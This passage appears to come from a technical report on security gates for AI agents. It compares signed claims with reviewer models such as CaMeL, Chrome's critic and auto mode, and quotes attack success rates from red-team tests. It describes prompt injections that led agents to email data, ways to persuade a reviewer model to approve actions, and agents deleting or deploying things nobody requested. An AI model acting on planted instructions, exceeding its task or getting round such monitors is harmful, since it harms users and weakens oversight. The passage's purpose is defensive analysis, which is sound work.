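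The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data elsewhere. The coordinating agent never obeyed the instruction, but it copied the summary, with the instruction inside, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email. To prevent this, the researchers passed trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. Across a larger set of attacks, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the separate channels. The separate channels lowered task success by about a further 3 points on the maintenance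 tasks.

CaMeL protects the planning model's interpretation from tampering but does not make it correct. If the model reads "clean up old branches" as a request to delete shared ones, it will write a program that deletes them, and the interpreter will run it.

### Chrome's separate checker

Google's Chrome browser applies judgment later, to each action its agent proposes. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, which was partly inspired by CaMeL. The agent's planning model reads web pages and chooses the next step, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping cart. The critic compares that step with the user's goal and approves or vetoes it. After a veto, the planner tries again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

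The critic receives a description of the proposed action but none of the unfiltered web content. Text planted on a page therefore cannot reach it directly, though a page can still mislead the planner into proposing something that looks reasonable. Because the critic has less information, it may not detect that a shop's description of a T-shirt is false, though it can probably detect that a bank transfer does not belong in a search for T-shirts.

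Chrome combines this judgment with other checks. A model that sees no web content decides which websites are relevant to the task, and the agent can use only those. Fixed rules restrict model-written web addresses to known public ones, because a made-up address could carry private data to an attacker. Another fixed rule requires the user's confirmation before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. The agent is also supposed to pause before making purchases or sending messages.

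In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still described the critic as the gatekeeper for Chrome's automated browsing, with explicit human approval before high-stakes actions. Neither of Google's accounts gives an error rate for the critic, so they show how a large company combines the checks but not how well the combination works.

### Fixed rules drafted by a model

A model's judgment can also be used well before an agent acts, to turn a plain-language policy into rules. People review the rules, and a policy engine then applies them. This would help developers whose security rules exist only in prose.

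In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) tried this on an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records. Other researchers had written the policy and coded 23 of its rules by hand. In the new system, one model drafts rules in Cedar, fixed tools check them for errors and contradictions, and another model judges whether they match the original text. The drafting model then revises the rules.

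The researchers replayed 300 recorded runs that had broken none of the 23 hand-coded rules, and the generated rules would have blocked 167 of them. The generated rules block more partly because they cover more of the policy, but the researchers also added some rules from the software behind the hand-coded version. The generated rules would have blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to write to a patient's record. Unlike a recording, a live agent could correct itself after a block and try again, but the test does not show that the agent would still be useful under these rules. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers who find a policy too restrictive may switch it off.

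The translation can also be wrong. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a model may drop a condition, invent one or misstate it, and that a policy engine cannot recover an intention missing from the rules. If the shop's written policy allows releases "after review, except during the Christmas rush" and the model leaves out the exception, the engine will approve every reviewed release on 23 December.

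*AutoCedar* (2026) tries to make such errors easier to catch. Before writing the full policy, its model writes short test policies. A "floor" describes requests that the final policy must allow, and a "ceiling" limits what it may allow. For the shop, a floor might require that a fully tested and reviewed release in October go through, and a ceiling might block everything in the last two weeks of December. A person or another model reviews these test policies, and software checks the final policy against them. If they conflict, they go back for review.

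Reviewing a rule once is a better use of a person's attention than approving thousands of actions. But the reviewer has to imagine the cases in advance, the same difficulty that makes contracts incomplete. These tools make rules easier to write, but they don't make it easier to verify what the engineer meant.

### When the two checks disagree

A gate that uses both signed claims and a reviewer model needs a rule for when they disagree. It can require both to pass, so that either can stop an action. Or it can let the model override a failed claim, so that an action runs if the claims pass or the model approves it.

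The effect on errors follows from simple probability. Let *a* be the share of bad actions a check lets through and *b* the share of good actions it stops, with subscript 1 for the policy engine and 2 for the model. The formulas assume that the two checks err independently.

| | Wrong approvals | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Both must pass | a<sub>1</sub> × a<sub>2</sub> | 1 − (1 − b<sub>1</sub>)(1 − b<sub>2</sub>) |
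| Model can override | a<sub>1</sub> + (1 − a<sub>1</sub>) × a<sub>2</sub> | b<sub>1</sub> × b<sub>2</sub> |

Suppose the shop's policy engine lets through 30% of bad actions, mostly because they meet every written condition, and stops 2% of good ones. Suppose also that the model lets through 17% of bad actions and stops 0.4% of good ones, which were auto mode's early rates. If an action must pass both checks and their mistakes are independent, about 5% of bad actions get through and about 2.4% of good ones are stopped. If the model can instead approve actions that the policy engine stops, almost no good actions are stopped, but about 42% of bad ones get through, which is more than with either check alone. If the two checks tend to miss the same bad actions, more than 5% will get through even when both must pass.

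A small experiment by Kadaboina shows the same tradeoff among reviewer models. Three Claude models examined 100 correct programs and 100 versions with deliberate bugs. When one objection was enough to reject a program, the group caught 99% of the bugs but also rejected 54% of the correct programs. When all three had to object, it caught 88% of the bugs and rejected 10% of the correct programs. Some of the supposedly correct programs had real defects, so the wrongful rejections are overstated, but the tradeoff runs in the direction the formulas predict.

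The two arrangements also differ in what an attacker has to do. If both checks must pass, the model can only block actions, so someone who persuades it to approve a release still needs the testing service's signature. This preserves the guarantee in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that text cannot cause an action the fixed rules deny. If the model can override the signature check, an attacker can get a release approved without forging or stealing anything, by giving the model a convincing explanation for the missing signature.

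Requiring both has a drawback when the claims are wrong or unavailable. If an offline scanner holds up an urgent security fix in version 4.2, a model with the power to override the requirement could judge that waiting is more dangerous than releasing, and that might be correct.

The reason a claim failed should therefore matter. If a scanner reports a critical flaw, that is evidence against the release, and a model that has not examined the code has little basis for dismissing it. There is no evidence either way when the scanner returns no result. Pramāṇa has separate outcomes for rejected and unverifiable claims, so a gate could make rejections final and allow further review of claims that nobody can currently verify.

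Some systems already limit which denials anyone can override, as auto mode does with its hard blocks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a gate that checks several conditions. A simulated person could override only denials of actions that needed approval. Even with these overrides, the gate lowered the agent's task performance by 8.6 percentage points because its other conditions still applied.

When both checks must pass, their order does not change the decision, but it affects the cost and what information the model receives. Running the policy engine first avoids paying for a review of a release that has failed its tests. It also lets the gate give the reviewer verified facts in place of the agent's own account. For example, a signed "tests passed" claim in a fixed format would give auto mode's reviewer the test result without exposing the reviewer to tool output.

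For a high-stakes action such as a production release, it is safer to require both checks and send exceptions to a person. That person's override can also be a signed claim. For example, if the scanner is down, the policy could accept a signed statement from the head of engineering that names version 4.2, gives the reason for skipping the scan and expires within the hour. The reviewer model could still flag the release if it contained anything other than the security fix.

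## When a check gives the wrong answer

Requiring two checks reduces wrong approvals only to the extent that they fail on different actions. Signed claims and reviewer models tend to fail for different reasons. A policy engine approves something its rules were meant to stop when a claim it relies on is false. The issuer may have been mistaken or careless, someone may have stolen a signing key or a valid token, or the claim may be out of date. A reviewer model can misjudge what the user allowed even when all its facts are right.

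### Genuine signatures on false statements

The web has relied on signed claims for decades. A certificate authority signs a certificate stating that a public key belongs to a website or internet address, and browsers and other programs accept certificates from the authorities on their lists. Before signing, the authority should check that the applicant controls that website or address.

According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Fina, a certificate authority in Croatia, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare runs that address, and millions of devices use it to look up websites. Fina said it was testing its own system and entered the addresses incorrectly. The signatures were genuine because Fina had used its real signing key. Cloudflare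 found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

The first public report came on 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after Fina issued the first certificate. By then Fina had revoked nine of the twelve certificates, some within minutes, but the oldest of the other three had been valid since May. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports before they began investigating on 3 September, and Fina revoked the last certificates the next morning. Outsiders could find the certificates because Fina had entered them in public logs, but Cloudflare's monitoring did not raise alerts for certificates of this kind.

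The risk to each program depended on whether its list included Fina. Microsoft's did, while those of Apple, Mozilla, Android and Chrome did not. Similarly, a careless testing service's mistakes could harm a hosting company that had agreed to accept the service, but not a card processor that had never agreed to.

### Stolen keys and tokens

Someone who steals an issuer's signing key can sign false claims. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Cloudflare says the break-in led to the public logs where outsiders later found Fina's certificates.

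A stolen token gives the thief only the permissions its owner already had, but those can be extensive. Salesloft makes Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites. It held tokens that connected Drift to customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data from at least 8 to 18 August 2025. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

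Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft of data. In its notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two services but did not mention the stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google made the theft public on 26 August. Two days later it warned that the attackers had also taken tokens for other services, and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

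Salesforce's platform accepted the tokens used in the thefts because they were valid, not because of a flaw in the platform. Agents that run on shared API keys, a common practice according to Otsuka and colleagues, are open to similar theft. Saavedra Martinez's delegation grants would be harder to abuse because the holder must also prove control of a private key. That protection fails if the thief gets the private key in the same break-in.

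### True when signed

A claim can also become false after the check but before the action, without any mistake or theft. Salfeld-Nebgen's examples are a licensing body revoking a licence, a newer build replacing the tested one, and a newly identified drug interaction.

The risk grows with the lifetime of the claim. Suppose 2% of doctors lose their licences each year, at a steady rate, and an agent presents a signed licence claim at a random time before it expires. If claims last a year, the average claim is six months old when presented, so about 1 in 100 of the doctors will have lost their licences since the issuer signed. If claims last a day, the figure falls to about 1 in 36,500.

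This calculation assumes that the issuer rechecks the facts each time it signs. If a service renews its signature every night from a register last updated in the spring, a recent signature doesn't show that the information is current.

TRUSTe, an American company that sold privacy seals to websites, had promised to review certified sites every year. The FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, called the problems isolated and said the company had done the reviews in most cases (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014).

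### Who pays the issuer

TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year and earned no fee from sites it refused. A business like this gains in the short run by approving more sites, and dishonest sites have a strong reason to want its seal. If the issuer checks too little, the seal can attract the sites it should exclude, which economists call adverse selection.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, used data from SiteAdvisor to test whether this had happened. SiteAdvisor's software visited websites, signed up for their mailings and installed their downloads to look for spam and unwanted programs. Edelman also examined a rival privacy seal from BBBOnLine, which evaluated applicants in more detail.

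| Sites | Number tested | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

TRUSTe's certified sites were thus more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. For a seal to be a good sign, trustworthy sites must receive it more often than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

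In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

The arithmetic is correct, and a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance, but its size depends on which sites are counted. The main comparison covers only popular sites. In a separate count of 1,554 TRUSTe members from January 2006, Edelman found 3.4% untrustworthy. BBBOnLine's better result is much less certain. It had 3 untrustworthy sites, compared with about 7 expected at the rate for uncertified sites, and the difference is not statistically significant. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, Edelman estimated that those with BBBOnLine's seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than those without it, but that difference is not significant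 either.

The study also didn't measure quite what TRUSTe certified. TRUSTe certified privacy practices, so a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. Edelman argues that users read the seal as a general sign of good conduct, so SiteAdvisor's tests fairly measured what they cared about. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. When an earlier version of the study appeared, TRUSTe (2006) rejected its conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first.

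Even with these reservations, the study is a warning to anyone writing rules for an action gate. A company that sells "safe agent" credentials to the makers of agents would have much the same incentives as TRUSTe. A rule that accepts such a credential before allowing a payment may be relying on a claim about something other than payments, such as how the agent stores data.

### Limiting the harm from a false claim

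Designers have four main replies to these problems, and each works better against some failures than others.

| Reply | Mistaken or careless issuer | Stolen key or token | Stale claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Little help, since the issuer can repeat the mistake | Limits the use of a stolen token, but not of a stolen signing key | Limits how old the fact can be |
| Revocation | Works once someone notices | Works once someone notices | Works if the issuer learns of the change |
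| Second, independent issuer | Helps if it checks the fact itself | The thief needs both keys | Helps if its information is newer |
| Liability | Gives a reason to check properly | Gives a reason to guard keys | Gives a reason to check again |

Short expiry has the advantage of working even when nobody has noticed a problem. But a short lifetime for access tokens does not stop a thief who also has a refresh token, which lets a program obtain new access tokens when the old ones run out. The tokens that Salesloft and Salesforce revoked included refresh tokens. Salfeld-Nebgen's attestations avoid this particular problem because the agent must return to the issuing service for every action.

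A second issuer helps only if it is independent of the first. If two services each wrongly report that a licence is valid once in 100 cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in the same case about once in 10,000. If both copy the same register, both will repeat its errors. In the shop's release policy, each service signs for different facts, so adding a second issuer would mean, for example, adding another testing service to rerun the tests.

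Holding sellers of seals liable for negligence would address their incentives directly. Edelman suggests this but notes that similar claims against credit rating agencies and auditors have had mixed results. In its own terms, TRUSTe told users not to rely on its certifications. It paid $200,000 to settle with the FTC, less than $200 for each review it allegedly missed, and took on new reporting duties. A penalty of that size gives a seller little financial reason to check more carefully.

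More careful checks also take longer. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau, and built up a backlog. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates before it closed the programme to new applicants. Automated checks such as software tests can keep up with demand more easily, but a medical board that investigates each licence by hand might also fall behind once thousands of agents need its signature.

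### Outside tests of reviewer models

People can mislead reviewer models, and the models also make mistakes without being misled. In its August 2026 article, Anthropic reported two outside tests of auto mode, one done with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and the other commissioned from Trajectory Labs.

In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. The reviewer's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

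Part of the retest used attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of the ones it had previously missed, which suggests that Anthropic had not merely patched the examples it was shown. But the reviewer also missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught. Anthropic does not give the number of attacks or say whether the stronger reviewer also blocked more harmless actions. It cautions that the 7% comes from cases built to defeat the reviewer and does not represent ordinary use.

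Trajectory Labs tested whether planted instructions could make an agent do serious harm, such as leaking private data or committing fraud. It wrote 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

| Agent | Success rate without a reviewer | Success rate with its reviewer |
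|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Without a reviewer, the Claude models already resisted almost every attack, so auto mode had very little left to stop, and its perfect score is weak evidence of how well its reviewer works. The same test is better evidence that Auto-review works, since its use was associated with a fall of more than two-thirds in successful attacks. The comparison between products mainly reflects the models behind the agents.

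Even if all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. Ten runs of one scenario are probably not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Trajectory Labs also used its own connection to the web browser for both products, which left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools.

### Why one test found 81% and another 17%

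In the test by Ji and colleagues, 81% of unsafe actions went ahead, which seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure of 17%. Part of the difference comes from file edits that bypassed the reviewer, which made up 51 of the 115 unsafe actions that went ahead. Excluding those edits, the share is still 70%.

Requests to clean up old stored files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and 49 of those 78 were file edits. In the other three kinds of task, 37 of 58 unsafe actions (64%) went ahead.

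The remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic took its cases from ordinary work, while the permitted and forbidden targets in the stress test might differ only in a ticket number or an owner. Auto mode's reviewer did not receive the results of tool calls, so it often had little basis for telling such targets apart.

Ji and colleagues suspect that the reviewer reacted to how broad a command looked. It let through 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request was broadest, though the mix of tasks explains part of that difference. On systems where mistakes would matter more, the reviewer blocked more actions but was not much better at telling permitted ones from forbidden ones. Misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while wrong blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

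The April 2026 test used one agent model and simulated tools, and Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information. Another Claude model decided which actions were unsafe, and a person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44. The 81% therefore applies only to an early version of the reviewer on one difficult kind of work.

Signed claims could have settled many of these cases. The system that runs a company's computing jobs usually records who submitted each one. It could sign a statement that job 4812 belongs to a particular user, and a policy engine could refuse to let an agent cancel anyone else's.

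### Two kinds of error

A signature check confirms exactly who signed a claim, but the claim may still be false. If the testing service signs a false result for version 4.2, the hub will accept it every time until the claim expires or someone revokes the service's key. A reviewer model judges the whole case and is approximately right, but its mistakes are less regular. It might block one branch deletion and allow a very similar one an hour later.

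This matters when an agent retries after a block. If every attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 43% of the time. Repeated attempts are not really independent, and auto mode returns to the user after three blocks in a row. But a policy engine that has not received a required signature will refuse every attempt.

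A false claim is also easier to correct once someone has found it. Fina could revoke its twelve certificates without affecting anyone else's. But changing a reviewer model's instructions or information can alter its decisions on unrelated actions, as it did in Apollo's test, where auto mode newly missed 2% of attacks.

However, a reviewer model's error rate is easier to measure than an issuer's. A company can estimate the model's error rate by running it on thousands of labelled cases before relying on it. Measuring how often an issuer signs false claims requires someone to check the underlying facts independently, as SiteAdvisor did for half a million websites. Nobody has done that for most issuers, so an action gate may apply its rules perfectly to claims of unknown accuracy.

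None of the studies discussed so far tested signed claims and a reviewer model on the same actions. Wu and colleagues came closest, comparing auto mode with CARE on 682 coding tasks. CARE applies fixed rules to a command's text and passes unclear cases to a language model. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks with auto mode and 15.0% with CARE, a difference of about one task. Without an approval step, it occurred in 19.7%.

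That near-tie does not show which design is better, because CARE does not check signed claims, and auto mode ran in a different software environment with an OpenAI model as its reviewer. But neither system observed what a command would do before approving it. With Caper, which runs the command in isolation first, harm fell to 6.7%.

Wu and colleagues also had a model predict a command's effects from its code, and gave the reviewer this prediction instead of a record of what had happened. With the prediction, 3.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% with the record. But the reviewer blocked as many harmless tasks with the prediction as it did with no information about effects, while the record almost eliminated wrong blocks. Reliable facts mainly helped the reviewer approve harmless actions.

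A direct comparison of signed claims and a reviewer model would depend heavily on which bad actions it included. Let *q* be the share of bad actions that break a condition covered by the signed claims, and *e* the share of those where a false claim hides the problem. The policy engine's rate of wrong approvals is then:

(1 − q) + q × e

Suppose false claims hide 1% of the problems that the conditions cover. The policy engine would then let through fewer bad actions than a reviewer that misses 17% of them only if the conditions covered more than about 84% of bad actions. If the reviewer missed 81%, the conditions would need to cover only about 19%. Signed claims would therefore work better for an organization whose bad releases nearly always fail a test or a security scan. A reviewer model would probably work better for one whose agents mostly cause trouble by doing things nobody asked for.

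## How far one failure spreads

A gate's error rate measures how often it fails, but not how many organisations each failure affects. If the shop misconfigures its own testing service, only that shop releases bad software. But if a vendor's reviewer model starts approving deletions that nobody asked for, agents at thousands of companies could delete things on the same day. Separate checks limit the damage only if they don't fail together. Both designs can have a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly independent checks fail.

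### When the reviewer stops answering

On 29 September 2026 an outage at Anthropic stopped many agents for up to an hour. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026), errors began at 14:00 UTC. Existing conversations had mostly recovered by 14:36, but many users could not sign in or start a new Claude Code session until about 14:59.

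A gate that loses its reviewer can fail open, which lets actions run unchecked, or fail closed, which blocks them. Auto mode fails closed. According to Anthropic's *Error reference*, it does not approve an action if the reviewer model is overloaded or returns an unreadable answer. Actions that never go to the reviewer, such as edits inside the project, still run. If a session has grown too long for the reviewer to read, Claude Code asks the user to decide, or ends the run if it is unattended.

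The choice between failing open and failing closed matters little when a vendor's whole service is down. Anthropic supplies both the agent's model and the reviewer, so such an outage also stops the agent, leaving no actions to check. The choice matters much more when only the reviewer fails. Users reported this in late September, according to a Japanese troubleshooting post by claudehowto (2026), *The server-side auto mode classifier gave no verdict (error) が出て*. Because the reviewer returned no verdict, Claude Code refused even trivial commands such as listing a folder, including some that users had approved in advance. In one report, it stopped altogether after ten missing verdicts in a row. Several users got working again by turning auto mode off.

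These reports come from users, not Anthropic, but they point to a weakness in failing closed. The gate blocked what it could not check, as its designers intended, and users then removed it. Those who went back to permission prompts relied on a check that caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

A backup model from the same vendor may fail at the same time. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) describes 80 minutes on 22 September when its Mythos, Fable and Opus models all had elevated error rates. Models can also share a login system. On 13 November, Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, and platform.claude.com* (2026) reported trouble signing in to both its chat service and Claude Code. A second vendor's model avoids both problems, as long as the shop's gate can reach it without the first vendor's software.

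### One update for every customer

A reviewer's decisions can also change without an outage. Most of auto mode's instructions are the same for every customer. If an update to those instructions made the reviewer treat "this looks ready" as permission to deploy, customers everywhere would get more unwanted deployments without having changed anything themselves.

Improvements spread the same way, so customers do not each have to find and fix the same weaknesses. But auto mode began to miss some attacks after Apollo's test, which suggests that even an update that is better on average can make some customers worse off.

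A vendor can limit the risk by giving an update to a small share of customers first and keeping the old version available. Customers can replay recorded actions through the new version and look for changed decisions. This test is easier with a policy engine because its answers do not vary from run to run. A change to one hub's policy affects only the organisations that use that hub.

### Models that make the same mistakes

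A natural remedy is to ask several different models. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared how 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

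| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of the similarity among accurate models may come from faulty answer keys, because models that all answer a mislabelled question correctly would be counted as sharing an error. Even so, a panel of the best models from different companies may be less varied than it appears. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had announced any connection between them.

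Shared errors also weaken a reviewer that comes from the same vendor as the agent, as in auto mode and Auto-review. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct, and it often inflated scores more for models from its own company.

Correlation can also cause reviewers to block requests wrongly. In a simulation, 20 employers each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if each employer had picked applicants independently at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably weak, so not all of this agreement was error. But every institution's reviewer could similarly refuse an agent's legitimate but unusual request.

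An action gate differs from a multiple-choice test because it has only two answers. If two reviewers both wrongly approve an action, they have necessarily made the same mistake. What matters is how often they are wrong about the same actions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures this for nine models that labelled 1,000 items, and converts the result into an equivalent number of independent judges:

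n<sub>eff</sub> = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

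Other panels have given similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Using different model families, prompt styles or training runs did not remove the shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote cannot select it when most of the panel shares a misconception.

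None of these panels reviewed agents' actions, so the correlation for action reviewers could be higher or lower. The figure of 0.391 still gives an idea of what is at stake. If two reviewers each miss a share *a* of bad actions, the share that both miss is:

a² + φ × a(1 − a)

If two reviewers each missed 17% of bad actions, as auto mode did early on, they would both miss 2.9% if their errors were independent and 8.4% if their errors had a correlation of 0.391. Adding the second reviewer would cut wrong approvals to about a sixth in the first case and about half in the second. Halving them may still justify a second reviewer for a production release.

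### Panels with programs and people

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a panel with more varied members. Computer programs, language models and human experts each examine parts of an AI system's recorded reasoning and vote on whether those parts are sound. Members stake money, which gives their votes weight, and they can lose it for bad work. The panel records its decisions on a blockchain. The design is meant to reach correct verdicts even if 30% of participants are trying to corrupt it, and in tests it withstood 20%.

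That protection is aimed at dishonest members, but several honest language models that misread the same request could also outvote the others. The programs and people are therefore probably the more useful additions. A program that recalculates a drug dose will not be misled by the wording of the request, though people can still share the models' blind spots if they see the models' arguments first.

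The panel was 72.4% accurate on benchmarks, better than the alternatives tested, but that would be too low for an action gate that relied on the panel alone. The panel also replaces one central component with others, because every decision needs the shared blockchain and the programs that count the votes.

### The central points of a federated system

Salfeld-Nebgen claims that no single party in a federation supplies the whole basis for a decision. Supporters of federation often make the broader claim that it has no single point of failure. Salfeld-Nebgen's claim is true of the evidence, since the hub cannot produce the testing service's signature. But every request has to pass through the hub, so no governed action can go ahead while the hub is offline.

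Without forging anything, an intruder who controlled the hub could register their own key as the testing service's, weaken the policy, or just carry out the release themselves. The damage stops at the shop if it runs its own hub, but if a thousand shops use the same hosted hub, the intruder can reach all of them, much as a fault in a vendor's reviewer model would affect every shop that relies on it.

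The shop can register the keys of three services by hand, but a hospital that deals with dozens of medical boards would probably rely on a root authority to vouch for the boards' keys, or on a published list of trusted issuers. Either would be another central point, and one that is easier to overlook. Browsers relied on DigiNotar in this way, so the break-in there endangered websites that had never been its customers.

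| Shared component | If it goes offline | If it is wrong or an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | Governed actions stop | Any governed action can run |
| Root authority | New issuers cannot join | False issuers look genuine |
| List of trusted issuers | Verifiers can use their last copy | Good issuers drop out or bad ones get in |
| Revocation service | Strict verifiers refuse every credential it covers | Withdrawn credentials work again, or valid ones stop working |
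| Signature algorithm | Not applicable | Attackers can forge claims from every issuer that uses it |

Federation still has an advantage here. Verifiers can work for hours or days from stored copies of keys and lists, whereas a reviewer model has to run again for each action it reviews. Each verifier can also choose which roots and lists to accept, so two hospitals don't have to have all the same weak points. The advantage shrinks if verifiers make the same choices, which they have an incentive to do because it is convenient.

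### Three issuers and two checks

Having several issuers does not by itself make a system more reliable. The shop's release policy needs answers from three services. If each is available 99.9% of the time and their outages are unrelated, all three are available together:

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.7%

Each service attests a different fact, so none can back up another, and an outage in any one stops the shop from releasing software. In a 30-day month, each service is down for about 43 minutes, but releases are blocked for about 130 minutes. Adding a hub with the same availability as each service lowers overall availability to 99.6%, compared with 99.9% for a single, equally reliable reviewer model.

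To get a backup, the shop needs more than one issuer for the same fact, and it has to decide how many of them must confirm it. Suppose each testing service is available 99.9% of the time and wrongly confirms 1% of the releases whose tests failed. If the services fail independently, the options compare as follows.

| Testing services | Enough of them available | Failed release accepted |
|---|---|---|
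| One | 99.9% | 1% |
| Two, and both must confirm | 99.8% | 0.01% |
| Two, and either is enough | 99.9999% | 1.99% |
| Three, and any two are enough | 99.9997% | 0.03% |

With two services, the shop can protect against either outages or false claims, but not both. Adding a third service protects against both, but requires running every test three times.

These figures are optimistic because the services may share a cause of failure. They might run the same testing software, for instance, or rent computers from the same cloud company. Engineers can represent this by splitting a check's failure rate *p* into a shared part and an independent part, where β is the fraction of failures with a common cause:

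P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each check fails 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared, two checks fail together about 0.11% of the time (0.001 + 0.009²), roughly eleven times the 0.01% expected from independent checks. A third check would lower this only to about 0.10%, because the shared failures affect it too. Once the shop has two checks, it would gain more by finding out what they have in common than by buying another of the same kind.

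The same arithmetic applies to reviewer models, but what they share is harder to find. The shop can ask two testing services which cloud they use, but it has no such direct way to learn which misconceptions two language models acquired in training.

### One algorithm behind many signatures

A flaw in the signature algorithm may be the most far-reaching common cause of failure in a federated system. In Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, the testing service and the drug-interaction checker both sign with the Ed25519 algorithm, so a flaw in it would undermine the evidence for both releases and prescriptions.

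On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about flaws of this general kind. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses and are withholding their methods. They described no immediate threat to the public.

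They also did not name any algorithm, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect only encryption or also the signatures on credentials. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers and based on different mathematics.

If an attacker could forge signatures made with a widely used algorithm, most of the usual defences would fail together. Short expiry would not help, because the attacker could sign a new claim at any time. Revoking a key would not help if its replacement used the same algorithm, and a second issuer's signature would be as easy to forge as the first's. A reviewer model would also be vulnerable, since it needs a secure connection to the agent's computer, but it might still flag a validly signed release that nobody had requested.

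The remedy is to make the signing algorithm replaceable. Each signed claim can state which algorithm the issuer used, and each verifier can keep a list of the ones it accepts. During a changeover, issuers can sign every claim with both the old algorithm and a post-quantum one. Verifiers must then require both signatures, because if either were enough, an attacker would only need to forge the weaker one.

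Federation slows the changeover. Anthropic and OpenAI had each planned to move their own systems several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. But a hospital that relies on fifty medical boards must keep accepting the old algorithm until every board has adopted a new one, or turn away doctors from the boards that haven't.

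### Choosing the fallback in advance

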